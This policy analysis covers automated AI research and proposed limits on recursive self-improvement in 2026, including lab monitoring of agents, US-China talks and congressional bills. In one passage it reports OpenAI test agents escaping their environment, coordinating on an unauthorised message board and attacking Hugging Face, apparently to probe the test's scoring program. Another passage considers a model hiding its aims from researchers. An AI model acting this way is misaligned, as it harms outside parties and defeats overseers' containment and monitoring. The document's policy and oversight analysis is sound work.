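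The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about as much as two people work in ten 40-hour weeks. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Measuring automation by how much code AI writes could hide such human contributions. A project would count as almost completely automated under a treaty that used this measure if an agent wrote all the software, even if a researcher chose the question, supplied the hypothesis and rejected the first three drafts.

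### What people still decide

OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It sorted the output of AI agents by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, the largest category was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

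This comparison understates any role agents have in planning, because OpenAI measured their output in tokens, the pieces of words that models produce. An agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence, while the code for that project might fill thousands of pages. The company's description of who sets priorities is better evidence that people still do the planning.

Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgement, the choice of what to try next. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn during a session with Claude, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for their next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session turned out preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview in 64%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong,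 the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

People also check the agents' work, but only a small part of it. At any one time in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of them. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees build tools to monitor the agents instead.

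If a treaty required the human approval called for in the 2024 Beijing statement before every action, Anthropic would have to stop most of its agents. The company might already comply with a treaty that required approval only for each project, because a person usually supplies the goal.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and conduct experiments with less supervision.

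### What researchers think

Researchers at the leading companies expected this gradual change. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the others worked at other companies or nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release models that could do it, and the risks and remedies.

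Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a path in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more of the research. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, so this appears to be the study behind Semafor's figure of 23 out of 25.

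The sample does not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who agreed had published on self-improvement or came through personal recommendations. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen the newest systems but had commercial reasons to believe in them.

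The study is less clear about how many people expected companies to keep their best research models internal. The abstract gives 17 of 25, but the results section reports half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question. Field and colleagues used Claude to help classify such answers, and only one member of the team developed the categories.

Some participants also discussed a treaty forbidding AI systems to copy or improve themselves autonomously, including the wording of the Beijing statement. They disagreed about whether such "red lines" were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. For instance, a test score is easy to check, but it might not show whether a system can improve itself.

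Others thought verification would be extremely difficult or would require unjustifiable surveillance. One said that a limit set too early could hold back beneficial work, and that a limit set too late would be useless. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depended almost completely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

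### Why the line is hard to draw

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in the service through which customers' software uses Anthropic's models. In another case Anthropic describes, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. A ban on using AI directly in AI development would probably allow the product fixes and forbid the training repair, although the same tool did both.

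Automated code review further complicates the distinction. Anthropic uses Claude to check proposed changes to its code for bugs and security flaws. If a person writes a new training program and Claude finds an error in it, Claude has contributed to the next model without writing any of its code. A ban that exempted automated review would preserve this safety check but leave AI involved in code that people wrote themselves.

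A government could not easily remove Claude Code from the market instead, because many people use it to write software that has nothing to do with developing AI. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the program.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as versions of the same model. According to the newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Anthropic designed Fable 5 to give worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. A company can therefore limit this kind of help within a product. However, the restriction does not apply to Mythos 5, and a prompt's purpose may not be clear from its text. A request to multiply large tables of numbers faster could help a weather forecaster or a company training a language model.

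The wording of a ban would not solve this by itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that researchers use "self-improvement" for automated AI research, but also for a model revising its own answer, training on data it generated, or rewriting the code of the agent it runs in. Under that usage, a model that corrects a draft before showing it to a user counts as self-improving, though no government has a reason to inspect it.

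A starting date is equally hard to choose. Anthropic's use of AI in its own development might have become self-improvement when it launched Claude Code, when Claude first wrote more than half of the merged code, or when Claude began to lead a measurable share of the research. Each date is reasonable, but work in the laboratory would have looked much the same the day before and the day after. A company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed objected to the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will suddenly start when somebody gets it working.

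A treaty could instead set a numerical limit, such as forbidding AI to lead more than half of a company's research. A company could then divide a project into ten small tasks and have an employee start each one. Officials might rate every task as collaboration, although the AI agents were doing the same work as before. The officials would need a common definition of a task and access to enough records to see which tasks belonged together.

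Restricting only the most capable models would also have limits, because researchers could switch to other models. In August 2026 OpenAI confined work on Astra, then its most advanced model, to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training and experiments that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Researchers allocated more computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the reduction and left the total amount of this work almost unchanged.

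## International calls and talks on self-improving AI, 2025–2026

From September 2025, scientists, AI companies, United Nations officials and heads of government called for international controls on advanced AI. By mid-2026, companies and their employees were citing self-improvement as a reason to prepare for a slowdown, though few of the calls specified which uses of AI they meant. The United States and China agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has published a commitment to limit the use of AI in AI research.

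### From red lines to an option to slow down

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. Its more than 200 prominent signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, what people must never do with it, and how to enforce these limits. The call leaves the choice of limits to governments and does not mention self-improvement, but the examples on the campaign's website include a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. That wording follows the 2024 Beijing statement but drops its requirement for human assistance, so a manager's signature on a fully automated project might count as authorisation.

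The organisers set an early deadline because waiting could leave "less room, both technically and politically, for effective intervention" (quoted in CoinGeek). By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any such limits.

Anthropic's June 2026 article on how much of its code Claude was writing describes the danger in more detail. *AI造AI！巨头预警的递归自我提升到底是什么？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Yesky, summarises it as three stages. In the first, AI assists researchers, who make all the decisions. In the second, AI designs, runs and evaluates experiments while people check the work only at key points. In the third, AI finds its own weaknesses and develops better versions of itself without human involvement. The third stage matches the narrow definition of RSI. The second is much vaguer, because a company could place the key points every day or once per model.

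Anthropic said of self-improving AI that "we are not there yet", according to Stuff, a South African technology site. It wanted the world to be able to slow frontier development temporarily if self-improvement greatly accelerated progress. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, described a stronger position in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026), saying that the company urged developers to consider slowing down or pausing.

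In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Business Standard reports that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet and did not propose particular mechanisms. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

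The phrase "automated AI development" could cover the coding agents that these companies already use. The signatories worried more that AI might later improve faster than people could understand or control it. OpenAI, in supporting the statement, said that acceleration might one day be "so high" that the world would need to pace it. This makes speed the reason to act, whoever does the research, but OpenAI gave no figure for what would be too fast.

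### The Hugging Face attack and the United Nations

That same month, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

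The agents were not developing a new model, so a ban on recursive self-improvement would not have covered the attack. But the attack made warnings about losing control of AI easier to believe, and laboratories also use large groups of agents for research. GDN Online reports that the office of Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, saw the incident as a sign that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards.

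UN human rights chief Volker Türk told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He wanted the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree at least on red lines. A paper he issued a week later apparently went further. According to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), Türk urged countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. This is Brakel's paraphrase, and Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, so Türk's own wording may be more cautious.

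On 21 September, as world leaders met in New York, the office of the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement led by Finland and Norway. The list published that day has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list, though the statement remained open for others to sign.

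The leaders called on companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders' text does not mention self-improvement. The ability to automate AI research could become one of its capability thresholds, but the text names none, and convening states does not oblige anyone to stop. Testing before deployment would also miss a model's internal use if "deployment" means release to outsiders, as it does in California's law.

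On 24 September, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and AI Safety Connect addressed this omission by asking governments to turn companies' self-imposed limits on RSI into a common threshold that outsiders could verify. CeSIA and The Future Society had also helped to organise the Red Lines call, and two co-founders of The Future Society started AI Safety Connect, according to Communications of the ACM. Their statement therefore shows one network making more specific demands, and is weaker evidence of agreement among independent groups.

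To set a common threshold, governments would need a common measure, but OpenAI and Anthropic count their agents' successes differently. If governments adopted the companies' own limits, the same agent might cross the threshold at one company and not at another.

The Future of Life Institute has worded its requests on recursive self-improvement in two ways, and the difference matters. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) calls for a halt to the *development* of dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Four days later, Brakel asked for limits on its *use*. Neither statement defines recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a model able to design its successor, then locked the model away, would violate a ban on development but comply with a limit on use.

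Aguirre also reports that at the United Nations on 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre adds that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council the next day and called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

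### What the United States and China put in writing

Three days after Trump's speech, his government announced an agreement with China. The two sides had already held a first AI dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After Trump's Washington summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, both governments published similar accounts of what they had agreed.

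According to the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the US and Chinese leaders would set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The Chinese text uses "AI", but the White House, announcing the same two measures, called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and said the two sides had agreed to use that term.

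The White House's use of "superintelligence" could cause trouble in a treaty. ControlAI and MIRI use the word for future systems far more capable than people, while the White House uses it for AI in general, including chatbots on shopping websites. An American official could therefore support talks on superintelligence without accepting any restriction on the systems that ControlAI and MIRI want to ban.

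Neither side's description of the channel makes clear what counts as an incident. It was also unclear what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An agent that broke into a foreign power station would presumably qualify, but a model that greatly accelerated research inside a laboratory might not, since the company would not think anything had gone wrong.

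By mid-November the incident mechanism was not yet working, and senior officials still mostly contacted each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Days before the next summit, the State Department announced an accord that commits the United States and nine partners to stopping the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI.

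### What officials said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. These topics could lead to a discussion of automated research, but need not.

Trump told reporters in Washington the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a notable change, because he had argued that regulation would slow American companies and help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, says he did not specify what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

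Bessent was more specific about military AI. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the same interview, he said neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The rule about all military decisions is broader than the other two, since it could cover software that reroutes a supply truck. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

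Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, China's official news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is Xi's proposal rather than a joint commitment, and it is not limited to military uses. A rule that all AI must remain under human control might cover AI laboratories, which a rule about military decisions would not, but it would raise the questions about human approval that the 2024 Beijing statement left open.

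Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. He may see no contradiction, because two governments could agree on guardrails without creating an international regulator. But any limit on AI research would control the technology to some extent, so it would be hard to reconcile with his statements.

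### Chinese companies and commentators

Chinese companies are also trying to automate AI research. On 17 September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a five-stage plan for recursive self-improvement. The plan starts with AI carrying out improvements that people designed and ends with AI that keeps refining its own methods of improvement, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

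The paper also narrows the definition of RSI to improvements that last beyond a single task and that successor systems inherit. This excludes a chatbot correcting one answer, which some researchers would call self-improvement. It may still include a coding agent's repair to a training program, if the company keeps the repair for its next model. The paper recommends testing updates in verified environments before using them, and does not predict when full self-improvement will arrive.

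The Chinese company Z.ai said in September that it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round, or up to $3 billion, on its next models and a "fully self-training system". An American limit that did not bind China would let such projects continue, though a researcher quoted by CNA thinks American companies are several months ahead and have more computing power.

Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer*, also proposes limits, set out as five levels of regulation. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra rules, but an AI that did most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. At the highest level, full self-improvement, the plan would forbid unsupervised development and require joint international assessment of every experiment. The plan is unusually detailed,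 but there is no sign that the Chinese government has adopted it.

*Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, has also published an article on an intelligence explosion. This suggests that the party considers the subject fit for official discussion, but it does not commit Chinese negotiators to a limit.

### Whether to negotiate a treaty now

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argued in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that the United States should promptly ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an international prohibition. He argues that such a ban is feasible now because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and because satellites can find the largest data centres. He warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could make dangerous AI much harder to detect within a few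 years.

Miotti acknowledges that Washington has little interest in cooperation but says people were equally doubtful about nuclear non-proliferation, and no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The comparison overstates what the treaties achieved, because the main one dates from 1968 and deterrence also helped prevent their use. His point about data centres is stronger, though satellites cannot show whether the AI agents running inside them are doing AI research.

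Employees of AI companies also argue for an agreement because of competition between the companies. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", because competitors would move ahead. A treaty could let all the companies slow down together, including those that already wanted to.

American officials put more weight on staying ahead. Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China secretly broke a treaty while American companies obeyed it, the United States could lose that lead. The disagreement with Gao therefore depends largely on whether each side could check the other's laboratories. Brakel wants countries to invest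 in verification hardware to make a future deal involving both powers possible. This suggests that even some supporters of limits do not think the verification tools are ready.

Other critics question the motives of companies that ask for controls. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) argues that only the largest developers can afford safety audits, so rules could protect them from competition. Yesky notes that Anthropic issued its June warning shortly after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and months after dropping its promise to pause training if it could not control the risks. These are good reasons to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, but they do not show that its warning is wrong. Critics have motives too, and Huxiu says the chip maker Nvidia opposes a slowdown because it wants to sell hardware.

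Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, suggested in July that laboratories start designing ways to slow development, before the American government gets involved.

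## Bills and company proposals to limit self-improving AI, autumn 2026

In the second half of 2026, American politicians and one AI company proposed different legal limits on self-improving AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving models until a new federal agency approves the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successors. Two other members of Congress want officials only to collect information.

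None of these proposals had become law by early December. Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders have supported calls for a bill.

### Bans on superintelligence and self-improvement

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid any person or organisation to develop or deploy superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

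Neither test mentions self-improvement. The disempowerment test resembles the definition in MIRI's draft treaty and is just as hard to apply. The performance test may cover too much because it does not specify whether a system has to match an average adult or the best specialists. A current model that writes software, translates contracts and solves mathematics problems arguably already matches most people across a broad range of tasks.

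Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors list no exemptions. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. During the pause, a laboratory could not build an advanced successor, whether people or AI systems designed it, so the pause would limit self-improvement more directly than the ban would. How much the pause would cover depends on the meaning of "advanced", which the summary does not define. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would receive.

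Part of this definition resembles the definition of superintelligence in an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The older definition is narrower because a system must meet several conditions at once. It must be able to work autonomously for long periods and match people in most domains. It must also have the potential to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could escape human control. The bill therefore treats self-improvement as one feature of a dangerous system and does not forbid it.

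The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closest to banning self-improvement itself. He gave CNBC a summary of it in late September. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity.

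What Khanna's ban covers depends on whether "recursive self-improvement" is read broadly or narrowly. Even on the broad reading, the wording targets models that self-improve, so if a coding agent rewrote the training program for the next model, a company could argue that the agent had improved a different model and not itself.

The part about shutdown controls is easier to apply. If the agent edits the settings that let monitoring software stop it, it has changed its own shutdown controls, however self-improvement is defined. A company can list the files that contain those controls and log every change to them. An inspector could then check the log without deciding how much of the research was done by AI.

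The reported criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, logging or containment, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. It is less clear what would happen to a company that ran a forbidden research loop internally and released nothing.

### A bill to measure self-improvement

After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Under the bill, which would not forbid anything, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own. CAISI would test frontier models for this ability before release, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office.

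CAISI's evaluators could also ask developers for their own measurements of AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and for the methods behind those estimates. Officials would need the methods because OpenAI and Anthropic measure their agents' work differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

The power to request this information is part of the bill's changes to testing agreements between CAISI and developers. A company that has not signed an agreement might therefore avoid the requests, and the sponsors describe no penalty for companies that refuse them. The bill would give officials better information about companies that already cooperate, but perhaps very little about others.

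### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or starting to use it internally. They would also have to accept outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Authorities could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

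The other principle is a "speed limit" intended to prevent recursive self-improvement in the narrow, fully automated sense. Amodei believes such self-improvement is not yet possible but may be soon.

The speed limit would require a wait before anyone could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish news report. Unless the agency extended it, the wait would end automatically, without the developer having to pass a test. The rule would not stop the developer from selling the new model during the wait, though officials might block the sale under another principle.

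Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Human researchers would use the time to study the new model before it influenced the next one.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic can work on security and safety research during this period once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

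If a developer finished training a model on 1 March 2027, Anthropic's rule would let it start using the model to improve a successor on 15 March. Under the proposed law, the developer would have to wait until 30 April or 30 May if its waiting period also ran from the end of training.

The wait would matter most if AI development became extremely fast. Even if training and testing took no time, a chain of models, each helping to build the next, could pass through about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, about six with a 60-day wait, and about 26 with a 14-day wait. But the rule does not limit how much better each generation can be.

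Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He is a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop racing towards superintelligence. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level of capability. Anthropic's rule would then add only 84 days in total. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, which might be long enough for a government to respond.

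Reuters reported that OpenAI also pushed for mandatory national safety rules in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes Amodei's proposal as more detailed than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, with more explicit limits.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy organisation, wants Congress to begin by creating a joint select committee, a temporary panel with members from both chambers. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* describes the possible threat from automated AI research as urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The committee could make one group of legislators responsible for the definitions that these bills currently handle differently, but it would not itself limit self-improving AI.

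### What each kind of rule has to define

| Proposal | Main rule | Who it covers | Exemptions | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence; no advanced AI development until an agency has set rules | Any person or organisation | None listed | Dissolution of companies; up to 20 years in prison | Announced in September; not law |
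| Human Control Over AI Act | No self-improving models, or models that change their own controls | Mainly frontier developers | Activity that the new agency approves | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system | Reported as planned in September; not law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No deployment without federal testing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Smaller models | At least $1 million a day | Introduced in 2025; not law |
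| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Federal tests and requests for companies' measurements | Developers with testing agreements | None listed | None listed | Introduced in 2026; not law |
| Amodei's speed limit | No use of a much more capable model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days | Frontier developers | Safety and security research, in Anthropic's trial | For Congress to set | Proposal; Anthropic is trying 14 days |

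A ban needs the most precise definition, especially if people can go to prison for breaking it. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Neither "a broad range of domains or tasks" nor "recursively self-improve" seems precise enough on its own. Legislators could add a test score or a computing threshold, but companies could then stay just below it.

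Amodei rejects a general pause or halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is a serious objection to a purely American ban. The Sanders–Casar and Khanna bills both address this by directing the government to seek agreements with other countries, but American companies would have to comply before those agreements existed.

Casar replies that slowing down is not enough and that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Häggström similarly compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down. Their disagreement with Amodei depends largely on what researchers could learn during a delay. A 90-day wait provides protection if studying a dangerous model for that long would probably reveal the danger, but it only postpones the harm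 if the model could hide its aims from researchers throughout.

Licensing lets legislators leave some details to an agency. Khanna's ban would effectively become a licensing system once the agency existed, because the agency could approve activities the law otherwise forbade. Legislators would still have to decide what requires a licence and what an applicant must show. If only training a large model required a licence, a company could use an existing model to automate its research without applying. A licence for automated research would cover this, but a company would need to know whether an engineer's coding assistant counted as automated research.

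Licensing also gives officials considerable power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei's plan relies on a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. His criticism applies even more strongly to Khanna's agency, which would license both training and deployment. Amodei would require authorities to follow clear procedures before blocking a model. Such procedures can restrain officials who act in bad faith, but they don't supply the expertise needed to judge a training method.

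A waiting period avoids the hardest question, which is whether a company's research is fully automated. It would apply even if a person supervised everything the model did. Officials would instead have to determine which models are "significantly" more capable, when training has ended, and which research improves future capabilities.

Each of these definitions creates a loophole. A company could make ten updates, none significantly more capable than the last, and never trigger the wait. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. A company that trained a model continuously might claim that training had not ended, so the law would also need to cover unfinished models that staff were already using.

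Researchers could also switch to older models during the wait, much as OpenAI's researchers did when the company restricted work on Astra. Amodei's rule would therefore delay only the extra speed the newest model provides. If the previous model could already do most of the research, the delay would have little effect.

Sales to customers would complicate enforcement. A company might start selling a new model during the waiting period, and a rival laboratory could use it to write training code. A rule that bound only the model's developer would allow this. If the rule covered everyone, the seller would have to detect such requests, whose purpose is not always clear. The exemption for safety research has a similar weakness, because some alignment work also makes models more capable.

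A reporting duty can work with a rougher definition because a slightly overbroad category would not send anyone to prison. Officials could ask for several measures, such as the share of code that AI wrote and the number of experiments it ran without human review, and drop those that proved useless. But a company could report a rapid increase in automated research and continue, and officials could not stop it until Congress passed another law.

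Companies can also write reports that comply with the rules but reveal little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that legislators could specify a risk report that an unwilling company could not easily game. He adds that companies are not giving embedded evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. Reporting would be more useful if officials could interview staff and examine the underlying records, which officials in California and New York generally cannot do under those states' laws on internal models.

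Lifland and colleagues prefer to have outside assessors estimate each company's contribution to catastrophic risk and the government set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. They say that auditors would still have to classify the interactions in which AI automates AI research, so this approach would not entirely avoid defining self-improvement. The estimates would also be very uncertain, and estimates of 0.9% for one company and 1.1% for another would be hard to compare if each assessor used a different method.

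### Whom the rules would favour

Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Some critics think he wants rules that suit his company. Le Pogam argues that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams would help them exclude competitors. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei acknowledges earlier accusations of regulatory capture, which means using regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

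If the speed limit covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's trial does, the leading company would have to wait while a competitor with a slightly weaker model would not. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could remove much of the leader's advantage and give companies that are behind time to catch up. Whether Anthropic would gain or lose from the limit therefore depends on whether it has the best model.

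Other parts of the plan are less convenient for Anthropic. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from imposing stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. thezvi, who often criticises Anthropic, supports both positions. A company that only wanted lighter regulation probably wouldn't ask for either, though a large company can afford lawsuits and fifty sets of state rules more easily than a small one.

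Khanna says he based his bill on conversations with AI safety nonprofits, including METR and MIRI, not on requests from AI executives. But he and Amodei both want outside assessors to work inside frontier laboratories, so a company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is designed to benefit it. Khanna's requirement that companies buy extensive liability insurance could hinder a small developer more than Amodei's waiting period would, even though no company wrote it.

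Separately from the 14-day wait, Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei says that no safety incident caused the delay and that the company will extend it if the work is not satisfactory by January. The delay is some evidence against the view of Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June call for a way to slow AI development was genuine. But outsiders cannot tell how much the delay slowed the company, because they do not know whether it would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

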